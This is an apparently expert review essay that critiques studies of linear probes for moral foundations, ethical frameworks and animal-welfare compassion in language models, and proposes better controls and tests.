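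Animal welfare is also nested in the topic of animals. If the vectors for animals and moral concern are perpendicular, applying the theorem to both gives

ℓ(animal welfare) = ℓ(moral concern) + ℓ(animals) + q

with q perpendicular to both. The additive probe from the earlier example is the case where q is zero. The theory excludes that case, because it requires a product of zero with any word that lacks the narrow concept, and an additive vector would have a positive product with words that have only one of the two properties. But the theorem starts from the assumption that the model has a proper vector for the narrow concept. Whether any model has one for animal welfare is an empirical question.

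Park and colleagues used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each noun category, they estimated a vector in Gemma-2B from some of the category's words and tested it on the rest. The remaining words scored close to the predicted value, and random words scored close to zero. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors. They also found the predicted right angles.

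The right angles are weak evidence for the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the analysis on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and found similar right angles. It also found them with untrained word vectors, and between joy and sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Whitening pushes word vectors towards right angles, and most vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The test on held-out words avoids this objection because it failed when the word vectors were shuffled. It supports the existence of vectors for ordinary word categories, but not yet the theory's claim about how narrow and broad concepts relate.

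### From angles to scores

These angles don't determine how a care probe scores a text about fairness. Each foundation probe was trained to separate one kind of moral text from neutral text, and its accuracy is measured on the same task. A probe that detects moral content in general could therefore get 100% on all six tests. The paper's appendices list the accuracy of every probe at every layer of two models, but only on the probe's own foundation.

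Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the probes carry over to the dilemmas. The trained directions ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of pairs for every foundation, although the thresholds for authority and loyalty no longer worked. This shows that the directions aren't tied to one style of writing, but a general moral detector would again pass the test.

For differences of means, the published cosines can be used to estimate roughly how much a fairness text raises the care score. If the care and fairness vectors have equal length, the cosine between them is the typical increase from a fairness text divided by that from a care text. With the average cosine of 0.41 from layer 0, a typical fairness text would raise the care score 41% as much as a care text does. That is just below a threshold halfway between neutral texts and care texts, so many fairness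 texts would be classified as care. The true percentage is probably higher, because noise in the estimated vectors lowers their cosines.

The estimate doesn't extend to the trained probes. The care probe's response to fairness depends on the angle between its weights and the shift that fairness causes in the activations, but the published figures compare one probe's weights with another's. Scoring all six sets of held-out sentences with all six probes would measure these responses directly. This would take little compute, since training the 1B model's probes, measuring their angles and resampling them took about five minutes on a laptop.

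## How moral probes score texts from other moral categories

Three studies from 2026 come closer than the angles do to measuring how moral probes respond to other moral categories. One reports separate moral foundations, another finds ethical frameworks that are distinct but entangled, and the third concludes that models barely distinguish virtue from vice. The studies compared different things, so their findings disagree less than they seem to.

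### Directions from vignettes, tested on Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues built their directions from one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl who smirks when a stranger drops a phone on the train. They started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Reblitz-Richardson also used, and had GPT-5 mini expand the set to a little over 200 vignettes for each of the five original foundations and for breaches of social convention. In the main test, a foundation's direction is the difference in mean activation between its vignettes and the convention vignettes. They used these directions to score posts from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, keeping only posts that human annotators had confidently given a single label.

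Their measure of success is

separation = W / pooled standard deviation

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the distribution of the other group's. If the two distributions have the same shape, W is just the difference between their averages. A separation of 0.5 then means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

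Seven base models (models not yet trained as assistants) and five foundations give 35 separations, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. Every AUROC was above 0.55. Authority had the highest median separation (0.39) and loyalty the lowest (0.24). The last two columns below are estimates that assume bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. They are close to the median AUROCs Yu and colleagues report for authority (0.61) and loyalty (0.56).

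| Result | Separation | AUROC | Comparison posts that score above the average post on the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the 35 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 44% |
| Loyalty, median | 0.24 | 0.57 | 41% |
| Authority, median | 0.39 | 0.61 | 35% |
| Strongest (sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 24% |

A probe no better than chance would have 50% in the last column. Even the strongest result doesn't fit Yu and colleagues' description of the foundations as "highly separable". With a threshold low enough to catch half of the posts about authority, the median authority direction would also flag about a third of the comparison posts. The differences may well be statistically reliable, but even small differences can be with enough posts.

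The choice of layer also biases the results in the directions' favour. For each model and foundation, the reported value comes from the layer with the largest separation on the same Reddit posts. Only layers where the foundation's posts score higher than the comparison posts are eligible, so the result can't be negative. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the comparison posts scored higher at 33% of layers on average. For fairness and sanctity, this happened in the last layers, where the separation was largest.

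However, the activations probably contain more moral information than these numbers reflect. Each direction was learned from tidy sentences of about 13 words but applied to Reddit posts, and the score comes from the activation at the last token, whatever that token is. Reblitz-Richardson's directions for the same foundation also agreed only weakly when they were learned from two different sets of texts. A probe trained on some of the Reddit posts and tested on the rest would show how much of the weak performance comes from the change of texts.

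The paper also describes the comparison group inconsistently, as posts without the foundation's label, as non-moral posts and as posts about social norms. A general moral detector could produce all 35 results if the posts are non-moral, but if they include posts about other foundations, part of the separation must reflect something more specific than moral content. The standardised measure is defined using the social-norm baseline, so I would count the range from 0.16 to 0.71 as evidence that the probes detect moral content.

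Emotional charge is another possible explanation, as it was for the directions from matched sentences. Yu and colleagues checked this with VADER, a program that rates a text's sentiment from its words on a scale from −1 to 1. Loyalty vignettes averaged +0.21, authority vignettes −0.19 and convention vignettes +0.01, so the foundations don't share a negative tone. But positive and negative words can cancel out in an average. The standard deviation was 0.13 for the convention vignettes and between 0.21 and 0.31 for the foundations, which suggests that the moral vignettes contain more charged words of both kinds. A direction for emotional intensity could therefore still separate the moral vignettes from the convention vignettes.

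### What post-training changes

Yu and colleagues also compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version. The effect of instruction tuning depended on the model family. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation for care rose by 0.35, and in Mistral-7B, the separation for sanctity rose by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five separations fell, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Instruction tuning also made the Llama directions more consistent. The share of layers with the wrong order fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model.

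The comparison is somewhat biased towards finding decreases because it uses the layer where the base model does best. Even if post-training changed nothing on average, the instruction-tuned model would tend to do worse than the base model at that layer. At each model's own best layer, the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models still do worse than their base models or about the same, so the decreases may be partly real.

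A larger separation from the convention baseline doesn't make a direction more specific. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the two models where this separation increased notably, are also among the three whose instruction-tuned versions distinguish least between fairness, loyalty and authority. Post-training can apparently make some moral content easier to detect while leaving other moral categories hard to tell apart. A probe validated on a base model therefore needs new tests on the version people use.

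### One foundation against another

In a separate test of whether probes can distinguish moral foundations, Yu and colleagues compared every pair of foundations directly. This comparison cancels any general signal of moral content, so a general moral detector can't pass unless it scores one foundation's posts as more moral than the other's.

Three patterns stand out across the 14 models:

- Loyalty and authority are almost indistinguishable. Their separation ranges from 0.06 to 0.27, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.52 to 0.58.
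- Sanctity is usually the easiest to tell apart, in 12 of the 14 models. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, its separation from authority is 0.82 (an AUROC of about 0.72), while loyalty and authority are only 0.07 apart.
- Fairness is closer to authority than to care, also in 12 of the 14, although Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care.

Reblitz-Richardson's cosines at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B fit all three patterns, though the differences are small. Two studies with different models, texts and methods thus found that the models' representations of the foundations do not follow the theory's division into individual and group concerns.

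A small separation between loyalty and authority may arise because the model represents them similarly, or because the direction learned from vignettes fails on Reddit posts. The second explanation is plausible for loyalty, which was hard to detect even against the convention baseline. Testing the same directions on held-out vignettes would help tell the two explanations apart. If a direction worked on those vignettes but failed on Reddit posts, that would suggest the change of texts caused the failure.

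Testing only on posts with a single label also leaves out posts that involve several moral concepts, which matter most when the concepts overlap. Suppose that care and authority contribute perpendicular vectors a and b of equal length to the activations, and that the probe's direction is a − b. A text about care scores high and a text about authority scores low, but a text about both gets the same score as a text about neither. For the same reason, an animal-welfare probe trained against texts about cruelty to people could pass a test on single-label texts but miss a text that condemns the treatment of both hens and the workers who catch them.

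The published matrix is symmetric, with one value for each pair of foundations, so it can't show whether the care direction responds to fairness more than the fairness direction responds to care. Yu and colleagues' method section also describes a matrix in which every foundation's direction scores every foundation's posts, which would reveal such asymmetries.

### Transfer between ethical frameworks

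In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) report as their main finding that probes transfer asymmetrically between ethical frameworks. They trained probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sections for deontology (rules and duties), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They then tested each framework's probe on the other four frameworks at a layer about 65% of the way through the network.

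These probes have a different task from the foundation probes. A justice probe predicts whether a scenario is just, not whether a text is about justice, and the virtue probe predicts whether a behaviour reflects a given trait. A probe that had isolated its framework's own standard would be near chance on any framework whose answers were unrelated. If all five probes detect one general dimension of acceptability, they should transfer well to one another, at least where the answers depend on acceptability.

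In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe reached 95% accuracy on its own framework, and the utilitarianism probe reached 84% on its own. The deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue, and the commonsense probe was 51% accurate on justice. In Mistral-7B, probes from other frameworks scored near chance on virtue, although the virtue probe did moderately well on those frameworks. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the commonsense probe failed on every other framework. Xu and colleagues conclude that this uneven transfer rules out a single good-or-bad dimension.

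That conclusion doesn't follow from accuracy alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the commonsense and justice probes read exactly the same direction, and that the prompts for the two frameworks produce these scores along it:

| Framework | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Threshold learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Justice | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The commonsense probe scores every justice text above its threshold of 2, so its accuracy on a balanced set of justice texts is 50%. The justice probe's threshold of 3 separates the commonsense texts perfectly. Transfer is this asymmetric even though there is only one dimension. AUROC would be 1 in both directions, so reporting it alongside accuracy would show that the asymmetry comes from the thresholds.

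A shift in scores caused by the prompt format could also explain why the probes remained highly confident when they failed. If a new format moves all the scores far to one side of the threshold, the probe will classify every text with high confidence and get half of them wrong. The formats do differ, since each framework has its own question and the utilitarian prompts present two scenarios where the others present one. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that the frameworks share features that trigger confident predictions.

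Checks that Xu and colleagues ran after submitting their paper weaken their case further. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. This is a serious failure, since a probe for an ethical standard should give a paraphrase about the same score. Klein's placebo edits barely changed the scores of probes for ordinary concepts, but those edits replaced a few words with synonyms, which is a milder change than rewording a scenario.

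In the other check, adding the probes' directions to the model's activations changed whether the model was more likely to answer A or B, but it didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. All the prompts end by asking for A or B, and the probes read the last token, so they may partly detect which letter the model is about to produce. Transfer would then depend on how each prompt format assigns letters to answers.

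Xu and colleagues still regard the transfer patterns as robust descriptive findings. The patterns may accurately describe these probes, but probes that depend on wording can fail to transfer because the wording changes. The results therefore don't show how separate the frameworks are in the model. The 67% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many virtue items have each answer, because always giving the more common answer can score above 50%.

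The paper's final experiment asks whether disagreement between the deontology and utilitarianism probes predicts inconsistent behaviour. For each scenario, the conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' predicted probabilities and c = 2|p − 0.5| is a probe's confidence. Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers per scenario and measured how much they varied. Conflict correlated with this variation at 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

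They acknowledge that difficult scenarios could cause both. Each scenario also comes from one framework's section of the benchmark, so at least one of the two probes is scoring a kind of text it wasn't trained on. The probes tend to be wrong with high confidence on such text, so an apparent conflict between two ethical standards may be a mistake by one probe.

### Virtue and vice within one foundation

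In Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, the comparison is mostly between opposite poles of the same foundation, such as care and harm. The data are short descriptions of actions from Social-Chemistry-101, a collection of crowd-sourced moral judgments. Each action gets a score for one pole:

score = (strength of the judgment / 2) × (estimated agreement / 4)

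For example, an annotator rated causing others to lose trust in you as −1 on a scale from −2 to 2, and rated agreement with this judgment as 3 out of 4. The action's score for betrayal is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

Li and colleagues ran about 16,000 actions, each followed by the words "is morally", through 23 models. They averaged each action's activations over all tokens, subtracted the overall mean, and then averaged the results for the actions with the maximum score on each pole. The cosine between the averages for opposite poles often exceeded 0.5 in the middle layers. Only the gpt-oss-120b models separated the poles on average, with cosines between −0.38 and −0.03. Size, architecture and safety training made little difference.

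They call this "moral indifference" and say that the models fail to separate opposing categories. But two categories can still be separable when the cosine between their averages is 0.5. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine form two sides of an equilateral triangle, so the averages for care and harm are as far from each other as each is from the overall mean. Whether a probe can tell care from harm depends on how widely individual actions scatter around those averages, which the cosine doesn't measure.

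A high cosine between care and harm may even be desirable for isolating a moral foundation. Both poles concern how someone fares, and a probe for moral concern about animals should respond both to praise for a hen sanctuary and to condemnation of cages. The relevant comparison is whether care is closer to harm than to fairness or loyalty. If all strongly judged actions have similar activations, they probably share moral intensity rather than the foundation.

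When the activations were clustered without labels, the clusters' agreement with the division into virtue, vice and neutral reached about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, but their agreement with the five foundations stayed below 0.15. Almost all of the highest scores came from layers where the algorithm discarded most actions as outliers. As in Reblitz-Richardson's clustering, the activations don't differ mainly by foundation.

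Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict all ten pole scores at once. Their measure is adjusted R², based on the share of variation that the predictions explain, and the best model reached only 0.26. Several features of the set-up make this figure look worse than the activations deserve:

- An action with two foundation labels becomes two entries with different target scores. The probe receives the same activation both times, so it can't get both right. This step turned 203,431 judgments into 251,514 entries, which means that at least 24% of the entries share an action with another.
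- Each score depends on one annotator's opinion, and no probe can predict the random part of it.
- The adjustment penalises large models heavily. With 10,000 test texts and 4,096 numbers per activation, an ordinary R² of 0.50 becomes 0.15. The usual reason for the adjustment is overfitting, but testing on new texts already accounts for that.

In the last layers, adjusted R² fell as low as −50,000, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model discards its moral information there. But a probe that always predicted the average score would get an ordinary R² of about 0, so such extreme values aren't evidence that the information is missing. They suggest that the fitting failed, perhaps because activations in late layers contain very large numbers, or that adjusted R²'s penalty for the number of predictors became very large.

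### Why the studies disagree

The table sets these results beside Reblitz-Richardson's probes, which classified held-out sentences almost perfectly.

| Study | Contrast | Test texts | Tokens | Result | Mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | foundation or matched neutral text | same source as training | all, averaged | nearly 100% accuracy | detecting moral content |
| Yu and colleagues, main test | foundation or convention | Reddit posts, after training on vignettes | last | separation of 0.16 to 0.71 | detecting moral content |
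| Yu and colleagues, pairs | one foundation or another | Reddit posts, after training on vignettes | last | 0.06 to 0.27 for loyalty and authority, up to 0.82 in the sanctity example | isolating a foundation |
| Xu and colleagues | correct answer within a framework | another framework's questions | last | 51% and 67% accuracy in two cases | shared acceptability, confounded by wording |
| Li and colleagues, averages | virtue or vice | crowd-sourced actions | all, averaged | cosines often above 0.5 | telling praise from blame |
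| Li and colleagues, probes | strength of all ten poles | crowd-sourced actions | both versions | adjusted R² of at most 0.26 | grading moral judgments |

The difference in texts probably explains most of the gap between the first two rows. Separating generated sentences from their matched neutral versions is much easier than transferring a direction from vignettes to Reddit texts. The third study's values are low because its probes had to predict how strongly one annotator condemned an action, which a probe can do poorly even if it can tell moral from neutral texts.

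The choice of tokens also affects results, including which layers look best. Li and colleagues found the clearest linear signal in early and middle layers when they averaged over tokens. When they used only the last token, the distinction between virtue and vice returned more sharply in the final layers. Yu and colleagues report that Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025) found the foundations most decodable in middle layers, but in Yu and colleagues' own test, separation in Qwen2.5-7B grew steadily towards the last layers. A researcher who tests an animal-welfare probe with only one choice of tokens or layers could easily miss where it works best.

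Of these results, only the pairwise comparisons directly test whether a direction can distinguish one foundation from another. They suggest that sanctity is often distinguishable, while loyalty and authority mostly aren't, at least with directions from vignettes.

### The pluralist and the harm-based reading

Yu and colleagues take their results as support for moral pluralism, the view behind Moral Foundations Theory. The pairwise results are the best evidence for this. If a model represented only a general sense of wrongness, a direction contrasting sanctity with authority should barely separate the two. Care and sanctity are also distinct from the other foundations in most of the 14 models, which differ in size and training.

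The dyadic theory is consistent with much of this, because the direction that separates each foundation's violations from breaches of convention could reflect perceived harm. Differences between foundations could come from the kind of harm or the subject matter. For example, posts about sexual morality and disobedient employees use different vocabulary whichever theory is correct. The clustering by Li and colleagues partly fits this reading, because it recovers virtue and vice more easily than the foundations. But virtue and vice differ in approval as well as harm, and a dominant shared dimension doesn't rule out smaller distinct ones.

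Even a large separation between two foundations could come from a single scale of how harmful their posts seem. The distances between foundations would then have to add up. If sanctity is 0.82 from authority and loyalty is 0.07 from authority, sanctity would have to be either 0.75 or 0.89 from loyalty. Checking whether all five foundations, including care, fit on one line would be a simple test, but only an approximate one because each pair has its own direction and best layer.

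A better test would use a direction for care to score posts from every foundation, then compare posts that people rate as equally harmful. The scores should be about the same across foundations if the harm-based reading is correct, but higher for posts about care if care is a separate concern in the model. The same design would work for animal welfare, with texts about hens and prisoners that people judge to involve equal harm.

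## Probes for animal welfare

CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a small research organisation that studies how AI systems treat animals, has trained a probe on animal welfare, which none of the studies of moral foundations did. *Compassion Probe V7 (Style-Controlled)* (CaML Research, 2026) describes this linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B and publishes its weights and training texts. The probe classifies texts like those in its training data almost perfectly, but those texts do not rule out most of the correlated features it could be detecting instead.

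### Welfare framing against economic framing

The training data are 106 matched pairs of texts about animals. In each pair, one text focuses on the animals' experience, sentience or suffering, and the other on efficiency, productivity or practical concerns. Both have the same length and neutral academic tone. In one pair about fish, the welfare text describes their nervous system and treats the calming effect of painkillers as evidence that they feel pain. The economic text describes how fish farms get better flesh quality by reducing physical stress.

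The control for style is new in version 7. CaML doesn't explain how the earlier versions went wrong, but if the compassionate texts are warm and the others read like business reports, a probe can succeed by detecting warmth.

CaML trained probes at four layers and recommends layer 12:

| Measure | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 93.0% |
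| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| Cross-validated accuracy | 98.1% | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

The figures in the first two rows are consistent with a test set of 43 texts, about a fifth of the 212. If so, the probe at layer 12 made one mistake, and the probes at the other layers made two or three. One mistake in 43 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 88% to nearly 100%, so these figures can't show which layer is best. Cross-validation slightly favours layer 8.

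Since 43 is odd, the split must also have separated the two texts in at least one pair. If CaML split the texts at random, about four in five test texts had their partner in the training set. The partner has the opposite label, so this doesn't reveal the answer. But most of the test scenarios would then have appeared in training, so the accuracy would be weak evidence of how well the probe works on new ones.

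The example code scores a text by the product v · h at the last token, where v has length one, and treats positive scores as welfare-focused and negative scores as economic. This omits the constant b that the classifier learned, which puts the learned boundary at a score of −b/‖w‖. That score needn't be zero, so a yes-or-no classification should include the constant.

### What the contrast leaves open

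Both texts in a pair are about the same animals, so the topic largely cancels out, as do tone and length. The probe therefore probably doesn't respond just because a text mentions hens, which is an advantage over a probe trained on animal-welfare texts and unrelated neutral ones.

However, removing the topic also removes the part of the concept specific to animals. In the earlier additive example, a contrast with neutral texts about animals left a direction for general moral concern. The same could happen here, since no training text expresses concern for people. Llama 3.1 8B may well have such a direction, because Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of language model features, lists a feature from a nearby layer with the automatic label "compassion".

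The economic texts cause a different problem because they aren't neutral. The difference of means subtracts whatever they have in common, so a probe along that direction can score a text highly just because it doesn't discuss productivity. The probe could also miss a text that combines welfare and economics, as real arguments about farming often do. An example is "Hens suffer in small cages and are owed more space, even if eggs cost more."

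The label "compassionate" is also debatable. The welfare text about fish reports evidence of pain without objecting to the pain, so a physiologist with no moral view about fishing could have written it. The economic text favours less stressful treatment, but for commercial reasons. The pair therefore contrasts attention to an animal's experience with attention to its commercial value, and neither text has to express moral concern.

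Four kinds of comparison text would help tell these explanations apart. The first two rows below resemble the training data, and all four explanations predict the same scores for them. The other rows list the missing comparisons.

| Text | Animal welfare | No economics | Suffering | Moral concern for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens in cages too small to spread their wings suffer and are owed more space. | high | high | high | high |
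| Hens in larger cages lay more eggs, which lowers the cost per dozen. | low | low | low | low |
| Prisoners in cells too small to lie down in suffer and are owed more space. | low | high | high | high |
| Night staff are owed the same holidays as day staff who do equal work. | low | high | low | high |
| Hens with a broken breastbone show signs of pain for several weeks. | low | high | high | low |
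| Hens descend from the red junglefowl of South-East Asia. | low | high | low | low |

The third row tests for concern about human welfare, the fourth for fairness to people, and the fifth for animal suffering described without concern. A probe for animal welfare should give the last four rows low scores. A probe that does so could still be adding a signal for animals to one for moral concern, and only a crossed set of texts like the earlier one can show whether it is.

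A researcher could write and score these texts in an afternoon. CaML publishes both the difference of means and the classifier's weights, so the researcher could also compare how strongly each correlate activates the two directions.

### The Animal Harm Benchmark as a yardstick

CaML tested the probe on more natural text by comparing its scores with scores on the Animal Harm Benchmark, now called ANIMA. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes the benchmark's original version, which has 26 questions. Many don't mention animal welfare. In one, a city wants to relocate a colony of urban foxes, and in another, a farmer asks for help scheduling a pesticide spray across 1,200 acres of corn.

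Another language model marks each answer as pass or fail on whichever of 13 dimensions apply to the question. The answer's score is the share of passes. Some dimensions concern the animals directly:

- whether the answer considers the animals' interests
- whether it acknowledges evidence that they are sentient
- whether it gives more weight to harming many animals than to harming a few
- whether it avoids caring less about some species because of their appearance or usual use

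Others concern the quality of the advice, such as whether the recommendations are realistic and whether the answer is more certain than the evidence allows.

On ordinary answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the benchmark's scores and a rank correlation of 0.39. A correlation of 0.43 means the probe accounts for about 18% of the variance in benchmark scores. If both scores are roughly normally distributed, the answer with the higher probe score also has the higher benchmark score in about 64% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The probe did much better on the training format, where its AUROC was 0.998.

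Part of the gap probably comes from the benchmark. It scores whether advice is realistic, which even a perfect animal-welfare probe wouldn't necessarily predict. Individual scores are also coarse. The answer about spraying is marked on three dimensions, so its score can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. If half of the variance in benchmark scores were noise, the probe's correlation with a noise-free score would be 0.43/√0.5, or about 0.61. Nobody knows the true share, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that they haven't yet checked the judge's marks against human experts' marks.

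The correlation could also overstate the probe's accuracy. Suppose answers about whether fish feel pain get high probe scores because they mention pain, and high benchmark scores because the question is about sentience. Answers about spraying corn might score low on both. The two scores would then correlate across questions even if the probe couldn't tell a caring answer from a careless one to the same question. Correlating the scores within each question would remove this effect. CaML also generated the training pairs from the benchmark's own scenarios, so the comparison tests the probe on new wording but not necessarily on new situations.

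Both measures may also respond to the same wording. The judge works from a list of indicators for each dimension, and the list for epistemic humility includes phrases like "based on current evidence". If the lists for other dimensions include mentions of sentience and pain, a probe that detects such mentions will agree with the judge whether or not the answer shows concern. Klein's restaurant probes showed that a probe can agree with its target and still respond strongly to a correlate.

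Brazilek and Tidmarsh's results show that benchmark scores depend substantially on things other than values. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.2%. After training on 5,000 samples from one of two ordinary instruction datasets with little connection to animals, it scored 17.2% or 20.4%, mainly because it had become better at answering questions. In another experiment, a model was trained on pro-animal questions and answers, and its score then rose from 40.4% to 51.7% after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction samples. A change in score is therefore weak evidence of a change in compassion unless the comparison model answers questions equally well.

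### Numbers of animals and equal treatment

According to CaML, the probe does well on acknowledging sentience and on evidence-based reasoning. It does poorly on scope sensitivity, such as the difference between one animal and a thousand, and on treating species equally. The strengths match the example about fish, where the welfare text presents scientific evidence of pain. A direction that represents talk about animal sentience would explain these strengths at least as well as one that represents moral concern.

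A probe that only detects whether a sentence expresses concern for animals should give similar scores to "Keeping one hen in this cage is cruel" and "Keeping a thousand hens in these cages is cruel", since both express it. Insensitivity to the number of animals therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe has failed to isolate the concept. This insensitivity is a weakness when someone uses the score to judge how well a model weighs harms.

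Unequal treatment of species is a more serious problem. The sentence "Dogs feel pain and deserve protection, but pigs are there to be eaten" expresses concern for one species and denies it to another, so a single score for welfare framing would not show an auditor which species the concern covers. A researcher could measure the effect of species separately by keeping the argument fixed and replacing "dogs" with "pigs" or "carp" throughout. If the score changed, the probe would be responding to the species as well as to the concern.

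CaML also warns that the probe measures how a model talks about animals, which may differ from how it acts. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests how models act. Its developers gave ten leading models booking tools and requests that didn't mention animal welfare, to see whether the models considered it anyway. A probe on the text of an answer can't replace this kind of test.

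### When welfare words pass for a change of stance

CaML matched tone and length but not vocabulary. In the fish example, one side mentions pain and painkillers, while the other mentions flesh quality and economic consequences. A study of training data shows that such a difference can be misleading.

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, studied which features of writing about animals change a model's stance when the model is trained on that writing. They built 1,000 matched pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten features, such as moral vocabulary, emotion words and hedging. For each feature, they trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another copy on the 100 without it.

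An earlier version of the experiment measured perplexity on texts about animal welfare. Perplexity is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, while the other eight features had none. But the passages with moral vocabulary also contained more animal-welfare words. For example, in one pair of passages about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, one used "moral duty" and "cruelty" and the other used "protocol" and "contamination risk".

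Brazilek and Dunn then wrote new pairs for the two features, in which the passages shared at least four animal-welfare words. The overlap, measured as the number of such words in both passages divided by the number in either, was at least 0.94. The differences in perplexity almost disappeared. The models had mostly learned to expect certain words, which looked like a change of stance in the original test.

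Their replacement test uses what they call "vocabulary-matched stance-contrast probes". These aren't linear probes, and they don't involve activations. Each is a question with two prepared answers, one of which supports animal welfare, while the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The two answers share most of their animal-welfare vocabulary, again with an average overlap of 0.94. For each of 50 questions, the researchers compare how probable the model finds the two answers:

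preference = (average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer) − (average log-probability per token of the other)

Before any training, Llama 3.2 1B preferred the pro-welfare answer to 48 of the 50 questions. Its average preference was 0.77, meaning that each token of the pro-welfare answer was typically about 2.2 times as probable as a token of the other answer. The preference was 0.17 higher after training on moral vocabulary than after training on the neutral versions. For Mistral 7B, the difference was 0.07. Moral language in the training data therefore affected this measure, although the earlier evidence for an effect had come from vocabulary.

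Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that, although the answers are matched on words, the pro-welfare ones use somewhat more declarative sentences and the others more concessions. They think the effects are large enough to reflect stance anyway. This is least convincing for certainty and hedging, because training on confident prose should make declarative sentences more probable on any topic. On Llama, confident claims raised the preference by 0.19, the largest effect of all ten features, and hedging lowered it by 0.14. The difference in sentence structure could produce this pattern.

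The 50 questions would still make a good test for CaML's probe. A researcher could run each pair of answers through Llama 3.1 8B and count how often the pro-welfare answer gets the higher probe score. A count near 50 would mean that the probe detects more than welfare vocabulary, though sentence structure would need a separate check. A count near 25 would suggest that the probe mostly detects vocabulary in natural arguments. The test also resembles people's disagreements about animals, in which both sides usually mention suffering but differ over how much it matters.

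### Does compassion for animals carry over to people?

If a model uses one representation for compassion towards anyone, a probe trained only on examples about animals will tend to find that representation. The best-known evidence on whether models do this for animal welfare comes from their behaviour. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, in which concern for animal welfare leads to good results. They trained a comparison model on documents produced in the same way about urban density, which they chose because it has similar political associations.

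After further training on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers, the animal-trained model scored 55.7% on the Animal Harm Benchmark, against 44.8% for the comparison model. It also showed more compassion than the comparison model on questions about people, both before further instruction training (p = 0.007) and after it (p = 0.009). Brazilek and Tidmarsh have elsewhere described the 11-percentage-point difference as the gain on the questions about people, but in the full paper it is the gain on the animal benchmark.

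The evidence about people is weak. Only five questions in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's benchmark are about human compassion, and others cover topics such as power-seeking. In one sample question, a user wants to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside an office, and an answer scores the point if it shows compassion for that person. If the p-values come from repeated answers to the same few questions, they show that the models differ on those questions, but not that they would differ on others. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also made many comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Many answers from the lightly trained models were incoherent. This happened equally often in both models, but the researchers admit that the two sets of documents might have improved question answering to different degrees.

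In their summary of the study, Brazilek and Tidmarsh infer that the training builds a general representation of compassion instead of separate rules for each kind of being. They didn't measure activations, however, and if the effect is real, at least two arrangements inside the model could produce it. Training could strengthen a single direction that answers about animals and answers about people both depend on, or it could strengthen two perpendicular directions that they respectively depend on. Scores on both benchmarks would rise either way, but a probe could easily separate the two kinds of compassion only if there were two directions.

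Several features of the training documents could have caused two separate representations to change together. Although the documents were meant to be only about animals, they repeat phrases such as "sentient beings" and "welfare considerations", which apply equally to people. One published example is a news story about welfare in AI development that doesn't mention animals. Many documents also claim that training an AI system to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant leads it to care about animals and other non-human beings. This may strengthen the model's general tendency to act as a harmless assistant, which would make it kinder to people as well. In a separate experiment, documents with this link to AI raised animal compassion more than documents without it, so the assistant's character seems to matter.

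Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that human-welfare documents would be a useful further control. If these documents raised scores on the animal benchmark as much as animal documents did, that would strengthen the case for a common cause. If they raised only compassion for people, the transfer would run only from animals to people, which a single shared representation can't easily explain.

Comparing activations could address the question more directly. Let Δ_animal be the average difference between the activations of the animal-trained and density-trained models on questions about animals, and Δ_human the same difference on questions about people. The cosine between Δ_animal and Δ_human should be high if training strengthened one shared direction, and near 0 if it strengthened two perpendicular ones. A high cosine wouldn't be conclusive on its own, because a change in tone or in the assistant's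 general character could also produce it. But a low cosine would be strong evidence against a purely general representation.

The directions for compassion for animals and compassion for people could overlap but still differ, as the directions for moral foundations do in OLMo-2. If so, evidence that training on one kind of compassion raises the other would reflect the component they share, and wouldn't show how large the component specific to animals is.

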